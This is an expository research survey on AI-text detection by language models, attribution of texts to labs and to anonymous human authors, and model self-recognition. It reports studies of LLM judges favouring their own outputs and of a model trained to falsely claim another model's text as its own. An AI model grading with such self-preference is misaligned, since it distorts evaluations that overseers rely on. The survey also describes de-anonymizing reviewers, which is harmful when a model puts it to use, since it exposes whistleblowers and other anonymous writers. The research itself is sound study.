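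The separation of ideas from prose comes from *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which gives a recent dispute as an example. In August 2026, Pangram labeled a Wall Street Journal op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and the editor defended the piece by saying the opinion was Druckenmiller's own. The label and the defense could both be right, because Pangram was judging the words while the editor was defending the argument.

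Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, a detector that reduces a text to an outline of its content and classifies the outline, which leaves out most of the original wording. They had models write from human plans of increasing detail. The share of texts IdeaLens flagged fell from 95% to 7% as the plans became more detailed, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the texts written from the most detailed plans.

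The ideas and the prose each have two possible sources, so there are four kinds of document. The table shows how often each of six systems correctly labeled the prose of each kind. ProseLens is another trained detector from the IdeaLens team.

| System | Human ideas, human prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas, AI prose | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 11,689 | 50 | 16,149 | 8,539 |
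| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 99.0% | 96% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 99.3% | 100% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 96.8% | 70% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96% | 96.7% | not scored |
| ProseLens | 99.9% | 100% | 93.9% | 45.7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram both caught about 97% of the fully AI texts. Of the 9,687 English human texts with trustworthy labels, Carbon wrongly flagged one (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none. The test is too small to rank the two, because Carbon's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.05% and Pangram's as high as about 0.03%. Opus 5.5 and Sol each flagged 0.1% of these human texts, and DeepSeek's model flagged 2.15%.

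On ideas, the three closed models averaged 89 to 90% across the four kinds of document, and IdeaLens averaged 87%. This average weights each kind equally, so the 50 stories that people wrote from AI plans count as much as the 16,149 fully AI texts, and one of those stories moves a system's average by half a percentage point. Sol labeled the ideas correctly in 36 of the stories, IdeaLens in 34 and Carbon in 31, but chance could easily produce these differences. Sol's overall lead over IdeaLens is still fairly solid, because most of it comes from the fully AI texts, where Sol was right 92.5% of the time and IdeaLens 85.0%.

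A frontier model can also be cheaper than a commercial detector. Desai and colleagues estimate that judging 1,000 documents at standard prices costs $27 with Sol and $376 with Pangram.

### Two years of improvement

The researchers also counted how often a model got both labels right for the same text in the 860-document sample. The table gives averages over the four kinds of document.

| Model | Released | Prose | Ideas | Both |
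|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open model) | October 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

A program that gave every text the same pair of labels would score 25% in the last column, so GPT-4o was close to guessing. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, scored 19.5%. Scores rose from 27% to 59% in 16 months, then to 91% in the next 11.

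GPT-4o did much better on most of the articles in the test by Russell and colleagues, but it did poorly on those written by o1-pro, a newer model. Many texts in the 2026 sample come from even newer models. The sample also contains human-written texts that an AI only edited, which the earlier test did not include.

### Where frontier models still fail

The closed models make most of their prose errors on texts with human ideas and AI prose. Even Fable 5.2 labeled only 81% of these correctly in the sample, compared with 96.5% of fully AI texts. Part of this is probably due to the study's broad definition of AI prose, which includes human text that AI barely edited and that a judge could reasonably call human. Pangram has no score here because it defines AI editing differently.

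Open models also have trouble with the opposite combination, stories that people wrote from AI plans. Kimi K3.1 Pro attributed the prose to AI in 12 of these 50 stories, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 15. The closed models in the table made at most two such errors. An AI-like plot seems to influence the open models' judgment of the wording.

Frontier models raise more false alarms on new text than on the benchmarks. Carbon flagged 0.5%, or about four, of 812 news articles that were published after every model in the study was released and that Pangram classified as human. That is some 50 times its rate on the older texts, and other frontier models flagged up to 5%. Pangram may have been wrong and the chatbot right in some of these cases, because journalists could have used models too new for either to recognize reliably. If so, the true false-positive rates are lower, but Pangram also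 misses more AI text than its benchmark results suggest.

Length also matters. Most of the texts in this study were long enough for small clues to add up. But when Laubrock gave short German chats to commercial models from early 2026, they missed most of the AI-written messages.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

Because the benchmarks are public, the models could have learned some texts or labels during training. Desai and colleagues tested this with 200 human-written and AI-generated stories that were newer than the tested models' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Memorized labels would have produced a much larger drop, so they can explain little of the result. The models also agreed with Pangram on 93 to 98% of 1,000 new articles, but Pangram is itself a detector, so this agreement doesn't establish that the models were correct.

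Dates can also leak a text's origin, though more subtly. Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a text's age as a reason it couldn't be AI-written, but replacing every year in a document with 2026 hardly changed its verdicts. However, among texts with human ideas and AI prose, it labeled the prose correctly 80% of the time overall but only 35% of the time when its explanation appealed to a date. Old dates may have caused those errors. More likely, the explanations mentioned dates when the prose contained few clues, for instance when an AI had lightly edited an old article. Those texts would be hard to classify with or without a year. Changing the years also leaves other clues to a text's age, such as the events it describes, so the test is stronger evidence that the verdicts don't depend on year numbers than that they don't depend on age.

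One of the twelve researchers, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which gave the project credits for its detector. Another works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and several built IdeaLens. The main finding, that a cheaper chatbot works as well as Pangram's detector, doesn't obviously benefit the company. A conflict of interest is more relevant to the test on recent news, where Pangram's verdicts were the standard for judging all the others.

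Vals AI, the testing company behind *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, published a separate evaluation of AI detectors on September 30, 2026. It used private writing samples, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data. According to Desai and colleagues, Vals AI found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors on AI prose.

### Exposure or general capability

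Newer models may be better at this because they were trained on far more AI text, because they are better at almost everything, or both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on data that mostly predates the spread of chatbot writing, so they had few examples of it to learn from.

A small experiment from June 2026 supports the first explanation. For *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs took 50 human passages and 50 AI passages from a public dataset that pairs human texts with AI versions of them. Each model had to answer in one word, with reasoning turned off where its settings allowed. Pangram paid for the experiment, and its chief executive suggested the idea.

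GPT-3.5 scored 49% and GPT-4 scored 52%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both from 2025, reached 69% and 71%, and by early 2026 both companies had models above 90%. But GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85% when n8programs put four labeled examples each of AI and human text into the prompt. A score on 100 texts has a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gain of 33. GPT-4 could evidently use the difference between the two kinds of text once it was shown examples, which suggests it had lacked exposure rather than ability.

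A second test gave a similar result. n8programs collected 1,526 passages, half human and half AI, that Qwen 3.7 Plus had misclassified twice. Without examples, GPT-5.5 labeled 86.8% of them correctly, and the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 72.9% correctly. With eight examples of each class, their scores rose to 96.2% and 93.8%, and the gap between them shrank from about 14 points to about 2.

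However, besides showing a model what AI text looks like, examples also show it that both answers occur and help it set a threshold for calling a text AI-written. In the 2023 tests by Bhattacharjee and Liu, GPT-4 flagged nearly everything in one dataset and almost no human texts in others, which suggests that its threshold was badly placed. Part of the 33-point gain may therefore come from a better threshold rather than from learning what AI text looks like. Measuring the AUC of GPT-4's answers without examples would separate the two effects.

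The examples also came from the same dataset as the test passages, so they could have revealed quirks of that dataset along with general signs of AI writing. Baidya and colleagues found that examples made most of the smaller models they tested perform worse, which suggests that using examples well takes some capability.

The main evidence for general capability is a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy on both labels and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many unrelated benchmarks. Desai and colleagues calculated it across the 61 models for which a score was available. But newer models tend to have both higher scores and more AI text in their training data, so a correlation this high would appear under either explanation.

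Comparing models of about the same age is more informative. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, its large, medium and small models, within about two weeks of each other. If their training data covers roughly the same period, they had a similar chance to learn from AI text. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku got both labels right for 84%, 72% and 55% of the documents, respectively. The gap was modest on fully AI prose (99%, 95% and 90%) but large on AI prose with human ideas (82%, 69% and 52%). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, an open model from October 2026, recognized only 56% of fully AI prose, so a recent release date isn't enough either.

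One version of Alibaba's Qwen Plus scored 55% in the test by n8programs, and a version released two months later scored 83%. This favors exposure over general capability as the explanation, because general capability rarely improves that much in two months, while a change in training data could easily have this effect.

Exposure to AI text probably matters most for recognizing ordinary chatbot prose, and capability probably matters most for harder cases that mix human and AI writing. Training on today's web provides plenty of exposure. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1% of the text on good-quality web pages from August 2026. At that share, inferring the author type also helps a base model more in predicting text. In the earlier worked example, the gain from knowing the author type rises from 0.0018 to 0.0043 nats per token, which is still tiny.

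The one-word answers also matter because a predictor continuing an essay can't reason between words. If models had needed pages of reasoning to recognize AI prose, their skill would be weak evidence of how they process text while predicting it. Asking for an explanation did raise Sol's accuracy on the ideas behind human-planned AI prose by more than 10 points, and reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the hard passages by a few points. But GPT-5.5 was right on nearly 87% of those passages with neither reasoning nor examples, so most of the information was available by the time it produced its first word. These are all assistant-tuned models answering a direct question, and a base model might not compute the same information when nobody asks for it.

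### Naming the laboratory

A model that can recognize AI-written text may also be able to identify its source. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and op-eds from the same 75 briefs, then asked five models to name the source of each text without giving them a list of candidates.

| Judge | Right laboratory: Anthropic, OpenAI or Google text | Right laboratory: eight other laboratories' text | Right exact model, all texts |
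|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models and Argon almost always recognize text from the three biggest laboratories. Sun and colleagues had reached similar accuracy with a trained classifier, but these models had no training for the task and could have named any developer. Opus 5.5 even attributed texts by Sol and Argon to the right laboratories, although both models came out after it. A laboratory's style therefore carries over to some extent from one version to the next, even though individual words and phrases change rapidly.

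Sol is an exception. It was among the best at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text, but it identified the laboratory for barely half the texts by the big three and mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic. A model can evidently recognize AI prose without being able to tell which AI wrote it.

Identifying the exact model is much harder. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half of the texts by the three oldest models, all from before mid-2025, and for none of those by the 24 models from 2026. Fable 5.2 named the right model for one of the 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. They usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead, as we would expect if they learned each style from text on the web. A model can't name a newer model that nobody had written about when its training data ended.

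The explanations describe the models from each of the three main laboratories consistently. GPT models hedge, point out gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms. Claude models treat opposing views charitably, use dry humor and end quietly. Gemini models stack up adjectives and invent sources for their news articles. Some clues are typographical, such as Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks and Claude's spaces around dashes. Many editing programs would remove such traces, so accuracy may well be lower on text that people have copied, edited and published.

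The three best judges wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude. Another explanation is that judges guess a famous model when they don't recognize a new one. The second explanation fits better for most open models that the judges mistook for Claude, because the judges cited few of the traits they normally associate with Claude.

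In the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, all three judges noticed the same dry humor as in Claude's, though Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% and 77% of the texts by the two previous Kimi versions to Moonshot. The researchers found the same shift when they measured style statistically, without relying on the judges, which may look for Claude's traits once they have decided on Claude. If distillation does spread one laboratory's style to others, it also makes AI text in general easier to recognize, since a model familiar with a few leading chatbots will partly recognize the style of the rest.

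### Naming the person

Researchers can use the same kind of prompt to ask a model which person wrote a text. For their main test, Desai and colleagues used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had been public. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had helped to run the conference's review process and ran this test alone, with ethics approval. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, or 50% if the name had to match exactly. Opus 5.5 reached 49%, Argon 38%, Sol 22% and DeepSeek's model 5%.

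The models can't have memorized these reviews, so they must have connected the reviews with what they had learned about the reviewers from other sources. Style is only part of this, because what someone works on and argues about also narrows the candidates considerably. In a side test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 saw only five keywords for each paper and had to name two people working in the area. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. The figure was 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% when it had the full text and was asked to name the author.

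A model's success at identifying a writer depends mostly on how familiar it is with that person. The researchers gave models only a person's name or username and asked how well they knew that person, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 didn't identify the writer of any of the 91 stories by people it didn't know. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, probably because the models learned from much the same public text. For the ICML reviews, the ratings predicted accuracy better than the reviewer's number of papers or citations did.

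Writing anonymously now offers less protection to people who have published a lot under their own name. Whistleblowers and survivors of abuse are among those with the most to lose. The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing. Developers could reduce the risk by training models to refuse requests to identify anonymous authors more often.

Fable 5.2 could name the author of only 4% of recent stories by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads, yet it correctly labeled the prose of every fully human text in the 860-document sample. It can therefore recognize writing as human without knowing who wrote it, just as Sol can recognize AI prose without knowing which lab's model produced it. These results fit the idea that the models have learned a general distinction between human and AI writing better than the idea that they only recognize known authors. The models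 could still reach the same answers by combining many separate cues, without a single variable for author type.

Knowledge of an author can also affect what a model writes. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and later asked it to name the author of each comment. Of the 166 users whom it knew and could identify from their real comments, it recognized 74 (45%) in at least one imitation. Of the 149 whom it neither knew nor could identify, it recognized none. The name was therefore enough to change its writing in a way it could later recognize, at least when it knew enough about the author. But Opus 5.5 was the only judge, so its imitations may have matched its own idea of these users more closely than they matched the users' real writing.

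## Tests of whether models recognize their own output

Claude Opus 5.5 recognized many of its own imitations of Reddit users when researchers asked it which user had written the comments. In self-recognition tests, researchers instead ask a model whether it wrote a text. Published results range from near-perfect accuracy to no better than guessing, largely because researchers call different tasks "self-recognition."

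### Own text against human text, against another model's, or alone

In some tests, a model gets one of its own texts and one by a person, and has to pick its own. In others, the second text comes from a different model. In a harder version, the model gets a single text and has to answer yes or no to whether it wrote it.

A model can pick its own text over a human one without knowing its own style. The model is told that it wrote one of the two texts, so if it has learned to describe itself as an AI, it only has to pick the one that looks machine-written. A model that could detect AI text perfectly but could not tell one AI from another would score 100% against human writers and 50% against other models. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses the term "self-recognition" for separating a model's news summaries from human ones, although it does so with a classifier that reads the model's activations.

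Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) also paired text by models with text by humans in their Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the design. A model continues the first 128 characters of a text, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original. In one task, the model has to say which of the two authors it is. In another, it sees a pair of texts labeled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2" and has to match the texts of a new pair to the same two authors. A model can do the second task by comparing styles, without knowing that it is one of the authors. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues' results were mixed, but some models were clearly above chance.

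### GPT-4 and its news summaries

The best-known positive result comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and asked it to identify its own. They presented every pair in both orders.

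GPT-4 correctly identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance overall, and on the CNN articles Llama 2 based every answer on a summary's position. All three models were most accurate when distinguishing their own summaries from human-written ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

When GPT-4 was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, it nearly always answered "no", even when the summary was its own. The researchers therefore compared its confidence that it had written its own summary with its confidence that it had written another one. The score is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so 0.5 means no recognition. On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.71 against human summaries, 0.64 against Llama 2's and 0.53 against GPT-3.5's. On CNN/DailyMail, the scores were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.51, in the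 same order. Much of the apparent self-recognition could therefore be ordinary AI detection, although that would not explain the 0.64 against Llama 2.

Training improved the scores quickly. After 500 training articles, GPT-3.5's average confidence in the right answer was 0.90 on new XSUM pairs and 0.96 on new CNN pairs. Some of the skill carried over from one dataset to the other, with scores of 0.74 and 0.76. According to the paper's summary of findings, Llama 2 also exceeded 90% accuracy, but the detailed tables show no score above 0.8 for Llama 2 after this training. These results show that the models can learn the distinction from labeled answers, but not that they could make it before training.

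### Security questions

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) adapted the security questions that banks sometimes use to verify customers. The researchers told ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write questions whose answers would help them recognize themselves. All ten models then answered the questions without being told their purpose. After removing answers that named a model or company, the researchers showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked it to pick its own.

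Many of the questions asked for arbitrary choices, such as inventing an entity with three unusual powers. This was sensible, because a model that knew its own habits could recognize the choices it would make. But models did no better on their own questions than on other models' questions, and no more than five models exceeded 70% accuracy on any single question.

To compare tests with different numbers of answers, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model scores each answer and picks the one with the highest score. They also assumed that scores for other models' answers follow a standard bell curve, and that the score for the model's own answer follows the same curve shifted by X. With two answers, X is the same as d'. An accuracy of 62% with two answers gives an X of 0.43, which would mean about 31% with five. After this conversion, results from the three formats agreed reasonably well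 for most models.

Some models scored above chance and others well below it, which guessing cannot explain. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Strong models chose their own answers, and weak models also chose the strong models' answers. The order roughly matched public capability rankings, except for GPT-4. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, so the models were apparently picking the better answer whichever question they were asked.

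Davidson and colleagues suggest that preference optimization could lead models to pick well-liked answers as their own, because it makes those answers look like something the model would write. If different companies' raters have similar tastes, the companies' models will also agree on which answer is best.

Answer quality did not fully explain the results. Opus picked its own answer 82% of the time when the answer began with a typical opening remark, such as a comment on the request, and 62% of the time when it contained neither such a remark nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, which often complimented the user, the figures were 80% and 67%. These two models may have recognized some of their own style, but the other eight scored between 37% and 55% on answers without such remarks or refusals.

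### Models that deny writing anything

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then went through all 2,000 texts one at a time and judged whether it had written each one. The average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. A model that always answered "no" would have been 90% accurate, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

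Those averages are a poor measure of recognition. Suppose a model correctly claimed 80 of its own 100 texts and wrongly claimed 180 of 900 others. Its accuracy would be 80%, below the 90% it would get by always answering "no", even though it could separate its own texts from the others fairly well. F1 is more informative here. The model in this example would score 44%, and one that always answered "yes" would score 18%. None of the ten models reached 30%, so judging by their answers, none recognized its own texts well.

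The models failed in opposite ways. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 labeled almost no texts as their own, while GLM-4.5 labeled nearly half as its own. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning leaned towards "no" on the grounds that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. One model was only 11.4% accurate on the long texts, so it must have labeled at least 786 of the 900 texts by other models as its own. This was evidently Gemini 2.5 Flash, because no other model usually answered "yes" to the long texts.

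A model's habit of giving one answer can hide its ability to recognize its own text, as it can with the earlier questions about whether an AI wrote a text. Bai and colleagues scored only the answers, so their test can't show whether the models that nearly always said "no" were unable to recognize their own text or had a high threshold for claiming it. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have trained commercial models to avoid such claims.

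In a second task, each model could no longer answer "no" and had to choose the author from a list of all ten. It was right between 10 and 11% of the time, no better than guessing. For the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these two families. A model also can't name itself correctly if it doesn't know its own name, even if the style seems familiar. GPT-5 once ruled out "gpt-5" on the grounds that no such model had been released, and GLM-4.5 said it was Claude in half of its replies to "Who are you?"

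### How the test format changes the result

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested the same models in several formats to find out why earlier studies disagreed. They collected responses from 21 models to 250 prompts about summaries, conversation, sensitive questions and code. The texts that models had to tell apart from their own all came from other models, so a general ability to detect AI text could not help. In the single-text format, they gave equal weight to accuracy on a model's own texts and accuracy on other models' texts, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

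Models' scores were higher and more varied when they judged pairs of texts than when they judged single texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own text around 80% of the time or more on all four kinds of task. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored well below 50% on several of them.

The strength of the rival explains much of this spread. St. Amand and colleagues measured strength with Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The judging model's accuracy on pairs rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100 points it was rated above its rival. Accuracy averaged 60% against an equally rated rival. If the trend were extended, it would be 90% against a rival rated 200 points lower and 30% against one rated 200 points higher. A study can therefore find strong self-recognition, none, or the reverse, depending on which rivals it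 includes.

The table gives estimated accuracy against an equally rated rival. The averages cover 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The results for individual models are without reasoning, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Two texts | Single text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 52% | 50% |
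| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |
| Average | 60% | 54% |

Even an ideal judge would score higher on pairs than on single texts. By the conversion used for human readers, 60% on pairs corresponds to 57% on single texts, which explains about half of the six-point gap between the two averages. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's 75% on pairs corresponds to 68% on single texts, and it scored only 51%. A strong bias toward answering "yes" or toward answering "no" would lower its single-text score in this way. So would a tendency to pick the better text in a pair, which helps less when the model sees only one text.

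St. Amand and colleagues take the scores above 50% against equally rated rivals as a sign that some models recognize more than quality. This is plausible, and Opus 4.1 is the strongest example because it does well in both formats. But an Arena rating reflects the average voter's taste, which can differ from a model's. A model that favors short, dry answers will tend to write them and also judge them the best, so it would pick its own text over that of an equally popular rival without recognizing it. In the paired format, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61 to 89% of the variation in how often it claimed to have written that text, depending on the kind of task.

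Text length has a less consistent effect. In the test by Bai and colleagues, accuracy fell on longer texts, even though more words should provide more evidence. This was mainly because some models changed how often they answered "yes". Davidson and colleagues found that longer answers strengthened models' tendency to choose by position. Length can also be a cue. St. Amand and colleagues, who did not control for length, cite earlier work in which Llama 3 8B recognized its own text less well after the researchers equalized the lengths.

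The single-text format is more relevant to a predictor reading a document, because the predictor is not told that one of two texts is its own and has no second text for comparison. On this test, most models up to 2025 had little ability to identify whether they had written the text.

### Finding another model's edits

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can also notice foreign text within its own. One model wrote a story, another rewrote part of it, and the first then had to find the rewritten part. Across 36,000 stories and six frontier models, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied greatly with the pair of models. Within a pair, one model could often find the other's edits more easily than the reverse. Edits were harder to find in longer stories and near the beginning or end of a story.

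Every story in this task contains an edit, so a model's habit of denying authorship doesn't affect the result. But the task doesn't strictly require self-recognition, because an edit can break the rhythm of a paragraph or contradict the plot, and any careful reader might notice. The lower accuracy near the beginning and end fits this explanation, since an edit there has surrounding text on only one side. If a third model that had written neither the story nor the edits found them equally well, we wouldn't need the first model's familiarity with its own style to explain the result.

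### Drawing out an unspoken distinction

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suspected that models distinguish their own text internally but fail to express this in their answers. They tested three open models of about 8 billion parameters each, one text at a time. After an intervention, average accuracy rose from 39% to 83% for Qwen3, from 49% to 66% for Llama 3.1, and from 49% to 88% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

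Zhou and colleagues recorded the model's last-layer activations for texts of known origin and worked out which directions were most typical of the model's own texts and which were most typical of the other source's. They then classified a new text by which set captured more of its activation, and changed the activation so that the model gave the answer that matched this classification.

The higher accuracy therefore comes from a classifier that the researchers built from labeled texts, and the model only repeats the classifier's output. For Qwen3, the classifier's accuracy was 99.5% against human text, 94% against ChatGPT's and 66% against Llama's. The highest figure is again for the comparison with human text, where detecting AI writing is enough to get the right answer.

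### What 2026 models can probably do

The newest models that St. Amand and colleagues tested came out in 2025, but there is indirect evidence about later ones. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the laboratory behind almost any text by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but rarely the exact model. A model that can do this and knows who developed it should be able to tell its own text from a rival laboratory's. Claude Fable 5.2 might do much worse when the other text is by the previous Claude model, whose style is similar.

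Whether this counts as self-recognition depends on what "self" means. A model can learn its laboratory's general style from older models' texts on the web, but the web contains none of the model's own writing when its base training begins. It could learn its own style only later, for example during reinforcement learning, when it trains on text it has just produced. It might also detect that its own text is unusually predictable, as the entropy results suggest, without having learned to report this when asked.

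### Whether recognition causes self-preference

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others. If the judge overrates its own answers, this self-preference can distort rankings and training. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favor their own text because they recognize it.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that win rates alone cannot show which is the cause. To distinguish them, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. Panickssery and colleagues had less direct evidence of bias. When two models judged the same pairs of summaries, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 1. If one model's summaries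 are better 60% of the time, the other's can be better only 40% of the time, so quality alone can't explain both models' preferences.

The researchers' main evidence for a causal link between self-recognition and self-preference is that training changed both together. As GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.90, its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. The researchers also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and found the same relationship between the two scores. They took this as evidence that the link was not a side effect of training on self-recognition.

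But the control results suggest a simpler explanation for the correlation. After training on vowel counts in CNN summaries, GPT-3.5 had a recognition score of 0.18 and a preference score of 0.17 on that dataset. Training on vowel counts shouldn't make a model worse at recognizing its own summaries or less likely to prefer them. More likely, the model had learned to choose between any two summaries by the same feature, whatever the question was. The vowel-count, recognition and preference questions used nearly the same prompt, and all required the answer "1" or "2". Training on self-recognition could have had the same effect, which would produce the correlation even if recognition never caused preference.

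St. Amand and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by a Qwen model as its own. When it then judged answers on a standard benchmark, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. This shows that training on false claims of authorship can redirect a judge's preferences. A similar doubt applies here, because the model may simply have learned to pick text in Qwen's style.

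Experiments with labels avoid this problem because they need no training. When Panickssery and colleagues labeled each XSUM summary with its source, GPT-4's preference for its own was 0.73. With the labels swapped, it fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 favored the summary falsely labeled as its own. On the CNN articles, swapping the labels lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels had no clear effect on Llama 2 on either dataset. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that such labels changed scores for identical content. Authorship labels can therefore bias a judge, at least in some models and tasks. The experiments don't show that judges infer authorship when there is no label.

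When texts are unlabeled, a judge model may prefer its own because the wording is familiar. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favor text with low perplexity, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models similar to themselves. Familiarity would explain this better than self-recognition would.

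Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference, however. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. If familiarity were the only cause, a ratio measuring self-preference should have dropped to about 1. It was 1.03 on a medical benchmark but 1.48 on a coding one. On the coding benchmark, it was 1.88 for outputs that the judges correctly recognized as their own and clearly lower for those they did not recognize.

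That difference is weaker evidence for recognition than it looks, for the same reason as in the paired tests: judges tend to identify text they consider good as their own. If a judge overrates one of its own programs, it will score the program too highly and also be more likely to identify it as its own. A preference for certain kinds of answer would then explain both the apparent recognition and the self-preference. Tests with author labels provide good evidence that believed authorship can influence a judge. In unlabeled text, familiarity and a shared preference for certain kinds of answer probably explain more of the self-preference than believed authorship does.

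Panickssery and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which researchers would reword a model's text until the model no longer recognized it, then measure whether the model still preferred it. The reworded text would have to be as good by the model's standards, and as predictable to it, as the original. Otherwise, a change in preference could have a cause other than the loss of recognition.

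## Internal signs that a model recognizes its own text

Many models deny having written anything, so their answers don't reliably show what they can recognize. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring something the model doesn't report, such as how confident its predictions are as it reads. Asvin G. and Lindsey did this in May 2026 with assistant-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B, all much less capable than the leading models of the time.

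### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, then read all five sets of answers, formatted as if they were its own replies in a chat. Each model's average entropy was lowest on the answers it had written.

Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama's result alone might have meant that Llama writes very predictably, but then the other four models would also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. If each model's lowest value had fallen on a random set of answers, the chance of all five matching their own would have been 1 in 3,125.

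When the researchers moved the answers to the user's turn or removed the chat markup, Llama's entropy was still clearly lowest on its own answers, but the gap was largest when the answers were in the assistant's turn. The pattern across the five models also held when all of them were told to be a pirate, or all to be a scientist. When Llama wrote and read answers in eight different roles, its entropy was lowest when it read an answer in the role it had written it in, and lowest of all when that role was the default assistant.

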